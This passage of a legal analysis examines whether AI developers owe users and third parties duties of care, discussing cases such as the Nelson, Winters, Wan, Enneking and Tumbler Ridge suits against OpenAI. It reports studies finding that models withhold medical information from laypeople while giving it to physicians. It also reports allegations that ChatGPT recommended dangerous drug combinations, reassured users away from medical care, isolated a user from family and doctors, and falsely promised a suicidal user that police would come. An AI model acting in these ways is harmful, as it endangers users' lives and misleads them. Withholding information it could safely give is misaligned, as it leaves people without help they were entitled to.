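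The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce also favours using existing law in its draft statement on harms from AI, which it put out for consultation in January 2026. The Taskforce is an expert group that publishes statements on how English law applies to new technology. In the draft, it considers false statements by chatbots under rules such as negligent misstatement. The Taskforce's statements do not bind judges, although the High Court relied on an earlier one about cryptoassets. Even if the Taskforce firmly stated that ordinary negligence applies, the student would still have to prove that this company owed a duty in this conversation.

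In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a small Canadian case, a British Columbia tribunal member found that the airline had owed a customer a duty of care and had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate. Jake Moffatt was arranging travel after his grandmother's death when the chatbot told him that he could claim a bereavement discount after his journey, which the airline's policy did not allow. The tribunal member awarded Moffatt about 650 Canadian dollars. Wong notes that the tribunal member cited no authority for the duty.

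The Air Canada decision is persuasive that customers should not have to work out which parts of a company's website they can trust. But Air Canada was the best possible source on its own fares, and Moffatt was its paying customer. OpenAI has no comparable authority on the effects of medication, and many of its users pay nothing. The student's claim does have an advantage over Moffatt's, because a physical injury is easier to bring within negligence than a lost discount.

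### Whether negligence law should go further

In his 2026 article *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ketan Ramakrishnan defends negligence as the main basis of liability for foundation models, the large general models on which assistants run. Much earlier scholarship on AI liability favoured other rules, but it was often about self-driving cars or medical devices. A foundation model can act as a speaker, a tool or an agent in almost any field, so Ramakrishnan thinks a flexible law suits it better than one built for a particular kind of product.

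He also argues that negligence better accounts for benefits that the developer does not capture. A user may pay nothing for sound advice. If the developer had to pay for every injury, however careful it had been, while collecting only a small part of the value of its good answers, it might withdraw help that was worth providing. Under negligence, it can avoid liability by acting reasonably.

Ramakrishnan wants courts to change negligence law in two ways. The first would extend the duty of care to economic or emotional injury when a model behaves much like a serious human wrongdoer. The student with liver damage does not need this change, because ordinary negligence covers physical injury. It could matter to a user who survived without physical injury after an assistant terrorised them or urged them towards suicide.

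The second is a malfunction doctrine, which he would borrow from product liability. A claimant could reach a jury without further evidence of carelessness if the model's conduct closely resembled a crime or an intentional wrong, or clearly fell short of the safety that people could legitimately expect. This would help the student a great deal, because the student can show what the assistant wrote but would struggle to find out which training decision produced it. The parties could still dispute whether a failure was clear. Reassuring someone about an obviously dangerous overdose should qualify, while a slightly optimistic answer about ambiguous chest pain might not.

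Supporters of strict liability argue, with some force, that a negligence claimant must identify a precaution the company skipped, which may be impossible when even the developer does not fully understand why a model failed. The injured user would then bear the cost of a risk from which a careful company profited. Gabriel Weil, whose work Ramakrishnan cites, would combine strict liability with punitive damages for advanced AI.

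The malfunction doctrine addresses part of this objection. For the worst answers, it would bring negligence fairly close to strict liability, although the company could still try to convince the jury that it had been careful. The two positions differ more over wrong answers that a careful company could easily have missed. For those answers, Ramakrishnan's argument about uncaptured benefits seems particularly relevant to general-purpose assistants, because refusing to answer health questions would lose the company little but could harm its users. Someone who thinks companies would buy insurance and keep answering has good reason to prefer strict liability.

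Ramakrishnan thinks neither form of liability is enough. A company that investigates a danger creates evidence that it knew of the danger, so the prospect of lawsuits can discourage it from looking or publishing what it finds. For example, claimants can now use the weekly estimates of suicidal conversations to prove foreseeability. He concludes that governments or credible independent experts must check developers' safety work before harm occurs.

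### The medical-advice lawsuits

Three suits against OpenAI in California state courts now raise the question of duty directly. They concern advice ChatGPT allegedly gave, so the claimants do not have to rely only on its failure to rescue anyone.

The family of Sam Nelson, a 19-year-old student, filed *Turner-Scott v. OpenAI* on 12 May 2026. They allege that he first used ChatGPT for homework and computer problems and later asked it about drugs. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Overdose Suit Targeting ChatGPT Drug Advice* (2026), the family alleges that ChatGPT at first refused such questions, but that an updated model began coaching him in 2024 and recommended a dangerous combination on the day of his overdose. *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After Teen’s Fatal Overdose* (Ticong, 2026) adds that he had reported nausea, and that ChatGPT allegedly suggested another drug when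 it should have directed him to medical help. He died after taking drugs and alcohol together.

If the family proves the earlier refusals, OpenAI will find it harder to argue that avoiding this advice was an impossible burden. The family also alleges that the model used Nelson's history of drug use to shape its suggestions, which would make its answers very different from a printed guide. OpenAI will no doubt respond that Nelson chose to take illegal drugs, but that concerns his share of the blame and the cause of his death more than whether OpenAI owed him a duty of care.

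OpenAI said that the conversations took place on a version of ChatGPT that is no longer available, and that ChatGPT is no substitute for medical or mental health care. Withdrawing that version may weaken the family's case for a court order against it, but cannot remove any duty that existed when Nelson used it. The family is also seeking damages and a pause on ChatGPT Health until independent reviewers have examined it.

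Scott Winters, a former pastor from Florida, sued on 22 July 2026. He alleges that he consulted ChatGPT for months about dizziness and unstable blood pressure (Quartz, 2026). It allegedly told him to rest at home in a recliner, and that he would need professional attention only after eight to ten more episodes. Doctors eventually found blood clots in both lungs. His lawyers also allege that ChatGPT appealed to his faith and encouraged him to withdraw from friends, family and doctors (Tech Justice Law, *Pastor Seeks Accountability After ChatGPT Allegedly Discouraged Him From Seeking Medical Care*). The suit makes eight claims, including negligence and breaches of consumer and privacy law.

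The Next Web's *OpenAI sued over ChatGPT’s ‘dangerous’ medical advice* calls this the first case of its kind, although Nelson's family had sued over drug advice ten weeks earlier. Winters's lawyers want chatbots to meet the standard of a licensed physician, but he does not need that standard to establish a duty. If the allegations are true, ChatGPT gave him a specific and badly mistaken threshold for seeking care, which is quite close to what the receptionist did to Darnley.

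OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri responded that ChatGPT "is not a doctor" and that nobody should use it in place of medical care, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *OpenAI faces lawsuit alleging ChatGPT provided inaccurate medical advice* (2026). That may help OpenAI argue that Winters relied on the answers unreasonably, but it does much less to show that OpenAI could ignore the risk that he would.

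The parents of Bowen Wan, a Chinese woman with severe epilepsy who lived in Seattle, sued OpenAI on 27 October 2026. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* reports their allegation that ChatGPT designed a schedule for tapering off the anti-seizure drug that was keeping her alive. The Straits Times' *She trusted ChatGPT with her medication decisions. It cost her everything* (2026) adds that ChatGPT reassured her about warning signs and that she averaged more than 1,500 messages a week in 2025. She died in February 2026 of sudden unexpected death in epilepsy. A medication schedule for one patient is highly personal advice, so *Winter* should be a weak precedent here. The harder issue may be whether the taper contributed to her death. EconoTimes' *Parents Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Helped Daughter Stop Epilepsy Drug* (2026) notes that no court had tested that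 claim when the parents sued. OpenAI will probably argue again that ChatGPT does not replace a doctor.

None of the three suits appears to have produced a ruling on duty by early December 2026. According to Tech Justice Law's *ChatGPT Product Liability Litigation Coordinated in California JCCP*, the coordinated California proceeding is in San Francisco and concerns GPT-4o, which is also the model in the Nelson and Winters suits. Swift (2026) reports in *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* that lawyers for the claimants told the judge in July that suits over suicide and other self-harm could soon rise from about two dozen to 50 or more. On 1 December, KQED reported in *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* (2026) that the families in the California proceeding were still waiting to learn whether the law could hold OpenAI responsible.

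## Decide whether anyone had to act to help a user in danger

Suppose the assistant never called the dose harmless. The student mentioned the tablets, and the assistant kept correcting the essay without suggesting a hospital. The student would then have to show that the company had a duty to help, and by default the common law imposes no such duty.

The classic American statement of that position is *Buch v. Amory Manufacturing Co.* (1897), a New Hampshire case about an eight-year-old trespasser who caught his hand in a mill's machinery. His lawyers argued that the staff should have removed him by force because he could not understand an order to leave. The court set aside a verdict in his favour. Chief Justice Carpenter imagined a man who sees a two-year-old on a railway track and could rescue the child at no risk to himself. If the man does nothing, he may be "a ruthless savage and a moral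 monster", but he owes no damages.

Under section 314 of the Second Restatement, realising that someone needs help does not by itself create a duty to give it. Proving that the company's software detected an overdose therefore does little for the student's case. English law has the same default rule.

One common defence of the rule is that it would be hard to decide which of many bystanders to blame. That defence is weak when a company is alone in a conversation with one person and could help by adding a sentence. But courts have not made an exception for easy rescues, and Carpenter's bystander could also have saved the child easily.

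In California, the student also cannot use the seven *Rowland* factors to avoid the rule. The state's Supreme Court held in *Brown v. USA Taekwondo* (2021) that those factors can limit a duty to protect someone but cannot create one. The claimant must first show that a recognised exception applies, which here could be a special relationship, a danger that the company itself created, or an undertaking to help.

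### Special relationships

Section 314A of the Second Restatement lists relationships that require one side to protect the other. Railways owe this duty to passengers, innkeepers to guests, businesses to visitors on their premises, and jailers to prisoners. The side that owes the duty must give first aid once it has reason to know that the other is ill or injured. Section 40 of the Third Restatement adds employers, schools and landlords.

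If a customer collapsed in the furniture shop's showroom, the shop would have to get help. A court would be making new law if it extended that duty to a customer who sends a suicidal message to the shop's website bot, because that customer is not on the premises.

Courts can add to the list, however. In *Regents of the University of California v. Superior Court* (2018), the California Supreme Court held that universities must take reasonable care to protect students from foreseeable violence in class. It considered how much students depend on the university for their safety and how much the university controls the risk. It also stressed that such relationships are limited and do not extend to the general public.

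An ordinary ChatGPT user fits this description badly. The user is one of hundreds of millions, can close the window at any time and does not rely on OpenAI for protection. A user who has confided in an assistant every night for months is more dependent on it, especially if it remembers their earlier conversations and has discouraged the user from talking to anyone else. Even then, the company controls the conversation but not the user's home or medicine cabinet.

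A deployer may already have the relationship with the user that the developer lacks. In *Nguyen v. MIT* (2018), the highest court of Massachusetts held that a university can have a limited duty to take reasonable steps if it actually knows that a student has stated plans to kill themselves, though MIT won on the facts. If a student describes such a plan to an assistant provided by the university, whether the university knows about it depends on whether a court would accept Wills's proposal to let a model's information count as the company's knowledge.

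### The pastors who did not refer

The closest California precedent against a duty to rescue involves pastors at Grace Community Church in Los Angeles County. Kenneth Nally, a 24-year-old member, had talked to several of them about his problems. In March 1979 he survived a suicide attempt. In hospital he told two pastors that he was sorry he had not succeeded, and they did not pass this on. He saw a third pastor for spiritual counselling eleven days before he killed himself.

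Nally's parents sued. An appeal court held that counsellors without a therapist's licence must refer suicidal people to professionals, but the California Supreme Court reversed that decision. Chief Justice Lucas (1988), in *Nally v. Grace Community Church*, pointed out that California courts had required people to prevent a suicide only where a hospital or doctor was treating the patient. The pastors had no control over Nally's surroundings, and foreseeing the danger or knowing of it did not by themselves create a special relationship.

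Lucas also thought the connection between the pastors' conduct and the death was tenuous. Five physicians and a psychiatrist had examined Nally in his last weeks, often at the pastors' suggestion, and his parents had rejected psychiatric hospitalisation. He worried that a duty to refer might stifle free and religious counselling, and that people might stop confiding in counsellors for fear of involuntary commitment. The last worry seems realistic, since a fifth of respondents in the survey by Varadarajan and colleagues used AI partly because they feared what would happen if they told a professional.

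An AI company can argue that, like the pastors, it knew of a danger but had no custody of the person at risk. The rest of the opinion helps it less. Lucas was protecting "voluntary, noncommercial and noncustodial relationships", and OpenAI is a business. Religious freedom made the court wary of setting standards for pastors, but that concern doesn't apply to AI companies. Nally's doctors also knew he was suicidal, whereas Sophie Rottenberg hid her suicidal thoughts from her therapist.

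The judges also disagreed about how much the duty should require. The appeal court had described it in half a dozen ways, some of which would have required a counsellor to ensure that a suicidal person was under psychiatric care. Justice Kaufman, joined by one colleague, wanted a much smaller duty. He wrote that because the pastors had presented themselves as competent to treat severe depression, they had to recognise the limits of their competence and advise Nally to seek professional medical care. Kaufman still voted for the church because he thought the pastors had met that duty.

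*Nally* makes it unlikely that a California court will require a developer to contact the police or relatives whenever a user seems suicidal. It is a weaker precedent against Kaufman's smaller duty, which an assistant could meet in one sentence, although the majority did not accept that duty either. The majority left open whether counsellors who present themselves as professionals could be liable, so an assistant that claims to be a therapist would lose much of the decision's protection.

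*Nally* also does not protect an assistant that talks people out of getting help. Nally's parents accused the pastors of doing that, but the evidence showed that the pastors had encouraged him to see doctors. Several families now make the same accusation against ChatGPT and have chat logs as evidence.

### Danger that the company created

Under section 321 of the Second Restatement, a person who has created an unreasonable risk must take reasonable care to stop it from causing injury. Section 39 of the Third Restatement is similar. This duty applies even if the original act was not careless, so a driver who blamelessly leaves an obstacle on a dark road must still try to warn others.

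This does not help the student whose assistant ignored the tablets, because that student was already in danger before the assistant replied. It matters when an earlier answer contributed to the danger. Suppose the assistant wrongly approves a dose on Monday, and on Tuesday the student mentions nausea while asking about a bibliography. The company should then have built an assistant that connects the nausea to the dose and tells the student to get help. The student could also sue over Monday's answer, but if that answer was a reasonable mistake, the student may have a better claim over the failure to warn on Tuesday.

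Sam Nelson's family alleges that ChatGPT recommended a dangerous combination of drugs to him and then, when he reported nausea, suggested another drug. If the family can prove that ChatGPT recommended the combination, OpenAI will find it hard to argue that it was only a bystander.

A developer might also discover, weeks after release, that one version of its model had been giving bad advice about overdoses. It might be able to identify the users who received that advice from its logs. Section 321 arguably requires the developer to make a reasonable effort to warn them, at least while a warning could still prevent an injury. No court appears to have decided whether an AI company has this duty.

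### Undertaking to help

A passer-by can leave an injured stranger on the pavement, but one who starts driving the stranger to hospital cannot stop halfway and leave them somewhere worse. Section 323 of the Second Restatement covers anyone who undertakes, free or for payment, to provide a service that they should recognise as necessary for another person's safety. They are liable for physical harm caused by their carelessness if it increased the risk or if the other person came to harm by relying on them.

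Someone who chooses to help owes a duty only within the service they took on. In *Williams v. State of California* (1983), highway patrol officers had stopped to help a woman after part of a passing truck came through her windscreen. The state's Supreme Court held that stopping did not by itself oblige them to collect the evidence she would need to sue the trucker. By the same reasoning, a company that shows a user a helpline banner has not taken on a duty to keep monitoring that user.

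Karen Enneking's suit over the death of her son Joshua in August 2025 tests how far a chatbot's own words can create an undertaking. ChatGPT allegedly told Joshua that it would escalate the chat for the police to intervene if he described imminent plans for suicide. He spent hours describing such plans on the day he died, but no one came. According to *Enneking v. OpenAI, Inc., OpenAI Holdings, LLC, and Samuel Altman*, an account of the case by her lawyers at Tech Justice Law, no system of human review existed.

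The statement may have resembled a real policy. In a 2025 blog post that Al-Sibai quoted in Futurism, OpenAI wrote that human reviewers look at the chats of users who plan to harm others and may refer imminent threats to the police. But it also wrote that it was not referring self-harm cases to the police, out of respect for users' privacy.

OpenAI would probably reply first that it never undertook to rescue Joshua, because no one at the company decided to offer him that service. *Moffatt v. Air Canada* is a reason to doubt that reply, since the tribunal held the airline to what its chatbot had told a customer. But it is a small Canadian case, and an American court could look instead at what OpenAI itself had announced.

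OpenAI could also argue that a promise alone is not an undertaking. The Second Restatement deliberately leaves open whether a promise is enough if the person who made it never starts to carry it out. In *Bell v. Hutsell* (2011), parents had said they would monitor their son's party and allow no alcohol. Two teenagers drank there and died in a car crash, and the Illinois Supreme Court held that the parents' stated intention was not an undertaking. Enneking's lawyers could answer that ChatGPT made its statement to the person who needed protection, and that he then did what ChatGPT had described.

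The conditions about risk and reliance are harder to satisfy. The false expectation of rescue left Joshua worse off if he would otherwise have called a friend or a crisis line, but it may have changed nothing if he would have told nobody. The chat log might show which is more likely, for instance if he wrote that he was waiting for someone to arrive. OpenAI could also suggest that he took the statement as a warning about losing his privacy, but that is hard to reconcile with his spending hours triggering it.

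Enneking's lawyers have not pleaded undertaking as a separate claim. The suit is for encouraging suicide, wrongful death, defective and negligent design, failure to warn, and unfair competition. The same facts may support a simpler claim. If ChatGPT falsely told a suicidal man that help would come, that was a careless false statement on which his safety depended, and it falls under section 311, the Restatement rule that also covers the wrong answer about the tablets. The claimant would still have to prove reliance but would not have to argue about whether a promise is an undertaking.

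OpenAI's alerts to parents are probably a better example of an undertaking than anything an assistant says on its own initiative, because OpenAI designed the alerts and told families about them. A parent who links a teenager's account may check the phone less often, which leaves the child less safe than before if an alert fails to arrive. The Youth AI Safety Institute's disputed report of missing alerts could therefore help a claimant.

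None of these arguments has produced a ruling. *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), a February court order, added *Enneking* to the coordinated California proceeding, which had grown to 33 suits by 1 December, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). In one of them, the father of 15-year-old Mathias Habib alleges that ChatGPT romanticised death and failed to end the conversation or alert the emergency services. Only the alleged failure to act needs one of the exceptions. It also raises a practical problem, because OpenAI would have had to find and reach an emergency service for a boy in Lebanon.

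### What Good Samaritan laws do

Good Samaritan laws shield people who choose to help from liability for ordinary mistakes. They don't cover someone who does nothing, so it is a mistake, and the usual one at this point, to cite them as the reason someone had to help. In *Nally*, Lucas took California's statutes as evidence that the legislature wanted to encourage private help by reducing liability, and he counted that against creating a new duty.

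A few American states put the duty to help and the legal protection for people who help in one statute, which makes the two easy to confuse. Minnesota's "Good Samaritan Law" requires a person at the scene of an emergency to give reasonable assistance, which can mean calling for help, and protects those who do from liability. Vermont has a similar duty, with a fine of up to $100 for violating it. California has no such general duty.

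California broadened its Good Samaritan statute after a case about a car crash. Lisa Torti had pulled Alexandra Van Horn from a wrecked car because she feared it would explode. Van Horn was left paralysed and sued, alleging that Torti had made her injuries worse. In *Van Horn v. Watson* (2008), the state's Supreme Court held that the statute protected only people who gave medical care, so the suit could proceed. The legislature soon extended the protection to non-medical help. The statute now covers anyone who, in good faith and "not for compensation", gives emergency care or assistance at the scene, unless they are grossly negligent.

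It is unclear whether OpenAI could claim this protection when ChatGPT gives bad advice about an overdose. A company can count as a "person" under California's health code, but payment is a bigger problem. Subscribers pay for the assistant, and free users may bring in advertising revenue or future subscriptions. OpenAI could reply that nobody paid for emergency advice in particular. But the legislature wrote that it wanted to encourage people to "volunteer", and answering customers through a commercial product is not obviously volunteering.

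The company also has nobody at the scene of the emergency, and a court would have to stretch that phrase to include a server that sends text to the student's bedroom. If the developer knew before release that the model reassured people about overdoses, the claimant would argue gross negligence, which the statute does not protect. The model doesn't need the statute's protection because nobody can sue it.

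Someone who uses an assistant to help another person is in a better legal position. For example, if a passer-by asks ChatGPT how to treat a burn and carefully follows instructions that turn out to be wrong, the Good Samaritan law probably protects them. That protection covers only the passer-by, so the injured person could still sue the developer.

### Countries that require people to assist

Much of continental Europe rejects the no-rescue rule. Section 323c of the German Criminal Code makes it a crime, punishable by up to one year in prison, to fail to give necessary help in an accident or common danger if the person could reasonably have been expected to help. Germany's Federal Court of Justice held in 2013 that the section also protects the individual victim, who can therefore claim damages for a breach.

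French law is more severe. Article 223-6 of the Penal Code punishes anyone who deliberately fails to help a person in danger, either directly or by calling for help, when they could have done so without risk to themselves or others. The maximum penalty is normally five years in prison and a fine of €75,000. French prosecutors can also charge companies for offences that their organs or representatives commit on their behalf, while German criminal law applies only to human beings.

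Section 2 of Quebec's Charter of Human Rights and Freedoms gives every human being whose life is in peril a right to assistance. Others must help in person or call for aid, unless this would be dangerous or they have another valid reason. Quebec's Civil Code also exempts rescuers from liability unless their fault is intentional or gross. California also protects rescuers from liability, but it normally does not require anyone to help.

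These rules would have a limited effect on the student's case. The German and French offences require intent, so a prosecutor has to show that somebody knew of the danger and chose not to help. A reviewer at the company who read the message about the tablets and did nothing might be guilty, but if only software processed the message, it may be that nobody knew. Quebec's civil rule is more promising for a claimant because it does not require proof of a crime, but a court would still have to decide whether a company can be said to know that a life is in peril when only its software has processed the message.

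A duty that depends on human knowledge also gives companies a reason not to have staff review chats, because the more chats staff review, the more emergencies they learn about and might have to act on.

### When silence is legally safer

American law creates a similar problem. Suppose one developer trains its assistant to ask suicidal users about immediate danger, employs people to review the worst cases and tells users about this service. Another trains its assistant to reply that it cannot discuss suicide. If a reviewer at the first company carelessly misses a message, the user's family can argue in court that the company undertook to help. The second company's users may be worse off on average, but their families have no such claim.

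Section 323 reduces this problem somewhat. The first company owes only reasonable care in the service it offered, and is not liable under that section if it left the user no worse off and the user did not rely on it. It can limit reliance by describing the service accurately, which the alleged statement to Joshua Enneking did not do. The second company still faces some risk, because a claimant may argue that its refusals are a product defect, and customers may prefer an assistant that helps.

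Still, a cautious lawyer could advise a company to promise nothing and review as little as possible. Lucas raised an early version of this worry in *Nally*, where he feared that a duty would drive volunteers away from counselling. Freeing commercial developers from any duty would not solve this, since those that try to help could still incur liability by undertaking to do so. Quebec addresses both problems, at least on paper, by imposing a duty on everyone and shielding careful helpers from liability.

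### Whether a known omission is enough

In *Defensive AI*, David Gringras argues that companies have misjudged which answers are safe. Companies train their models to say less about medical dangers, expecting to be wrong less often and to face fewer lawsuits. In his tests, most leading models hedged when a layperson described alarming symptoms but gave the full clinical picture when a physician described the same ones. He concludes that companies are systematically withholding information their products can provide, and that this can itself be grounds for a lawsuit.

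Gringras bases his argument on section 323. He accepts that no company had to answer health questions, but argues that one that chooses to answer them must do so with reasonable care. His main example is a woman with headaches, poor peripheral vision and unexplained weight loss. The model responds that headaches are common, that screens strain the eyes, and that she might see a doctor if the symptoms continue. Gringras calls this "crowding out", because she would have stayed worried and might have made an appointment if the model had not answered.

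He relies on two New York cases. In *Zelenko v. Gimbel Bros.* (1935), staff at a department store moved a sick woman to the store's infirmary, where no passer-by could notice that she needed an ambulance. They left her there for six hours, and she died. In *Florence v. Goldberg* (1978), the police had regularly supplied a guard at a school crossing, and parents relied on this. A car hit a child on a day when no guard came, and the state's highest court held the city liable.

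Both cases support Gringras when an incomplete answer makes the user less likely to seek help. But such an answer is closer to the glowing reference in *Randi W.*, where the schools misled people by leaving out what mattered, than to a pure omission. The woman with the headaches could therefore sue over what the assistant told her, without needing an exception to the no-rescue rule.

Scott Winters's case shows how much of the theory overlaps with ordinary negligence. According to Tech Justice Law's *Winters Complaint* (2026), hours before his medical emergency he told ChatGPT about odd twinges and a tenderness in his groin that worried him, and asked whether to go to hospital. ChatGPT allegedly reassured him. Groin pain can be a sign of a clot in a leg vein, and doctors later found clots in his lungs. If ChatGPT gave no warning about clots, that would matter a great deal, but Winters can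 challenge the reassurance itself.

The theory would extend the law further if the assistant said nothing reassuring. Suppose it had answered the woman, "I can't assess symptoms. Please see a doctor." It would have withheld the likely diagnosis, but probably would not have made her less likely to seek care. Gringras would emphasise that the company knew about the omission and could easily have fixed it. Those facts are good evidence of carelessness once a duty exists, and might justify punitive damages, but they do not create the duty. Carpenter's bystander also knew about the child and could easily have saved it, and under *Nally*, foreseeability and knowledge are not enough to create a duty.

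The comparison with physicians has a similar limit. It shows that a fuller answer was technically possible, which helps a claimant prove that the company could have done better. But a model may process a question differently when a doctor asks it, so the comparison does not establish Gringras's assumption that the model identified the tumour in the layperson's conversation and then suppressed it.

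A claimant also has to prove that crowding out happened to the particular user, because some people would have made an appointment if the assistant had refused to answer, and others would have done nothing.

A recent English case suggests that a court might require proof that an AI company knew, or should have known, that its assistant was displacing other help. In *Tindall v. Chief Constable of Thames Valley Police* (2024), a driver who had crashed on black ice had been trying to warn other motorists. The police arrived, put up a warning sign, cleared the debris and left, taking the sign with them. Malcolm Tindall died in another crash soon afterwards. The Supreme Court accepted that a person can be liable for displacing help that someone else would have given, but the claim failed because the alleged facts did not show that the police knew, or should have known, about the driver's efforts.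 An AI company has some notice that its assistant could displace other help, since people regularly tell the assistant that they are deciding whether to see a doctor.

Gringras limits the duty to what the company undertook, in answer to the objection that his theory would make every encyclopaedia liable for what it leaves out. He argues that three paragraphs of analysis addressed to "you" are a larger undertaking than a list of links. This limit is sensible and fits the law on personalised advice, but it also lets a company reduce its duty by offering less.

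Gringras thinks that the safest course for a company is to give complete information with suitable context and tell people when to see a doctor. But under his theory, a company could take the easier course of refusing all health questions, including the student's question about the tablets. He accepts that no company had to answer health questions in the first place, so section 323 would not stop one from refusing.

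## Decide whether police or possible victims had to be warned

So far the person in danger has been the user. Suppose instead that a man asks an assistant to improve his CV, mentions that a former colleague got him sacked, and over the next week describes how he will attack that colleague at work. The colleague has no account with the assistant's provider and doesn't know about the conversation.

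The no-rescue rule applies here too. Under section 315 of the Second Restatement, nobody has to stop one person from harming another unless they have a special relationship with one of the two. The company has none with the colleague, so a claim for failing to warn depends on its relationship with the man.

### The therapist's duty to protect

The leading case began at a University of California hospital in 1969. Prosenjit Poddar, an outpatient, told his psychologist that he was going to kill a young woman, whom the psychologist could easily have identified as Tatiana Tarasoff. Campus police detained Poddar at the psychologist's request, but found him rational and released him when he promised to stay away from her. Nobody warned Tarasoff or her family, and Poddar killed her about two months later.

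In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), the California Supreme Court allowed Tatiana Tarasoff's parents to sue the therapists of Prosenjit Poddar, the patient who had killed her. The therapists' relationship with Poddar gave them a duty to protect Tarasoff, although she had never been their patient. When a therapist concludes, or by the standards of the profession should have concluded, that a patient poses a serious danger of violence to someone else, the therapist must take reasonable care to protect that person, for instance by warning them or telling the police.

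The court was ruling on a demurrer, so it did not decide whether the therapists had been careless. It rejected the claim that the campus police should have warned Tarasoff. The officers knew about the threat and had detained Poddar, but they had no special relationship with either of them. An AI company will compare itself with the police.

Lior (2026), in *Tarasoff Meets the AI Age*, counts 29 states that require therapists to warn or protect, 17 that only permit it and four that do neither. California has narrowed the duty. Since 1985, a therapist there has been liable only if the patient communicated a serious threat of violence against a reasonably identifiable victim, and can satisfy the duty by making reasonable efforts to notify the victim and the police. In *Thompson v. County of Alameda* (1980), a county had released a young offender who had said he would kill a child in his neighbourhood,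 and he soon did. The state's Supreme Court held that the county had no duty to warn because he had threatened nobody in particular.

### What the company shares with a therapist

Like a therapist, the company receives confidences that people may keep from everyone else, sometimes over months. It may be the only one able to learn of a plan to harm someone. It can also suspend the account or call the police, and it often has a name, an email address or payment card details to give them.

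But a therapist has examined the patient and is trained to judge whether a threat is serious. The patient has usually come for treatment, and the therapist can often start the process of committing a dangerous patient to hospital. The man with the CV came for help with a document. Nobody at the company has met him, and nobody there will read his messages unless the company's software flags them.

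An Ohio appeal court considered a similar claim in *Godwin v. Facebook* (2020). A man posted on Facebook that he intended to commit murder, and minutes later he shot a stranger, Robert Godwin. Godwin's family argued that Facebook knew about the danger from analysing its users' data. The court held that Facebook had no special relationship that required it to control the killer or warn others. The decision does not bind California courts, and Facebook had not conversed with the killer, but it is probably the closest precedent in the companies' favour.

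### Whether to extend the duty

Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, supports a narrow duty to warn for AI companies, limited to conversations that automated systems have flagged as dangerous. Therapists who warn a victim must break confidentiality that professional ethics and the law protect. AI companies owe their users much less confidentiality, so Lior thinks the duty might be easier to justify for them. The duty would also let courts ask an ordinary negligence question about what people at a company knew and did, without first deciding whether a model is a defective product.

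The point about confidentiality is weaker than it looks. Users have little legal protection, but many confide in an assistant as if they had more. Weak legal protection could equally be a reason not to create another way for their conversations to reach the police.

Lior accepts that even trained therapists find violence very hard to predict, and that violent talk online is so common that many reports would concern people who were never going to hurt anyone. The *Tarasoff* majority's answer to the first difficulty fits some AI cases well. The parents alleged that the therapists had predicted the violence, so the therapists could hardly avoid liability by showing that prediction is difficult.

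Justice Clark, who dissented in *Tarasoff*, feared that the duty would cause more violence than it prevented, because dangerous patients would stop confiding in therapists and lose the benefit of treatment. There is some evidence for this in a 2014 study by the economist Griffin Edwards, who compared states as they adopted such laws and estimated that mandatory duties raised homicides by about 5%. His comparison can't show what happened between therapists and patients, and someone who stops confiding in a chatbot doesn't give up treatment. But an assistant might sometimes talk a user out of an attack, and it can't do that if the user is afraid to mention the plan.

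A broad duty to warn would give companies another reason not to review chats, though Lior expects courts to reject such wilful blindness. Courts may do so, but they would need a basis for the duty other than *Tarasoff*, which applies to a professional who is already assessing the patient.

### Tumbler Ridge

In June 2025, OpenAI's automated systems flagged the ChatGPT account of Jesse Van Rootselaar, a resident of Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, for "gun violence activity and planning", according to a lawsuit described in *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026). OpenAI's Intelligence and Investigations team then reviewed the conversations. The claimants allege that the team found a credible threat against real people and recommended alerting the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP).

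OpenAI banned the account but did not contact the police. According to Lior, OpenAI said the conversations did not meet its threshold for a referral, which required evidence of an immediate risk of severe physical harm to others. Van Rootselaar opened a second account and kept using ChatGPT. OpenAI says it learned of this account only after the attack.

On 10 February 2026, Van Rootselaar, 18, killed her mother and her 11-year-old half-brother at home. She then went to the local secondary school, where she killed five students and an educational assistant before killing herself. Around two dozen other people were injured.

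The two sides disagree about who decided not to call the police. Plaintiffs who sued in September allege that public relations officials under Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, overruled the safety team, and that Altman approved the decision. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, called it "absolutely false" that Lehane was involved and denied that political or public relations factors played any part.

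That dispute might matter a great deal to a jury considering punitive damages, but the duty to warn depends more on what the reviewers concluded. If they decided that Van Rootselaar was a credible threat, OpenAI is in much the same position as the therapists in *Tarasoff*. If they thought she was fantasising, the families must argue that OpenAI should have recognised the threat, and it isn't obvious which profession's standards would apply.

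Altman later wrote to the town that he was "deeply sorry" that OpenAI had not alerted the police. British Columbia's Apology Act would stop the families from using the letter as proof of fault in that province. California law protects expressions of sympathy after an accident, but not admissions of fault, so the letter may be more useful to them there. Even an admission that OpenAI should have called the police would not establish that the law required it to.

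After the first suits, in April, OpenAI said it had strengthened its safeguards and improved ChatGPT's responses to signs of distress. It also wrote that it notifies the police when conversations indicate "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others". This wording is close to the threshold that OpenAI says it applied in 2025. The word "imminent" is a problem because an attack eight months away is not imminent in the ordinary sense, however credible the plan. California's statute for therapists does not require the threat to be imminent.

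### The lawsuits over Tumbler Ridge

The families of seven victims of the Tumbler Ridge shooting sued OpenAI and Altman in April 2026. Thirty people who had been at the school, including students, teachers and a principal, filed new suits on 2 September. They allege that OpenAI failed to notify the police and that it aided and abetted the shooting. British Columbia's premier, David Eby, blamed OpenAI for the new suits and accused it of walking away from mediation, according to The Canadian Press' *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (2026).

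The province filed its own suit in California on 21 September. It asserted that "one telephone call to the RCMP could have prevented the tragedy" (Owen, *B.C. sues OpenAI*, 2026). The province also wanted to see the shooter's conversations, which OpenAI had refused to share (Weichel, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*, 2026). In October, OpenAI went to court in British Columbia to challenge a demand by the province's privacy commissioner for documents (The Canadian Press, *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting*, 2026).

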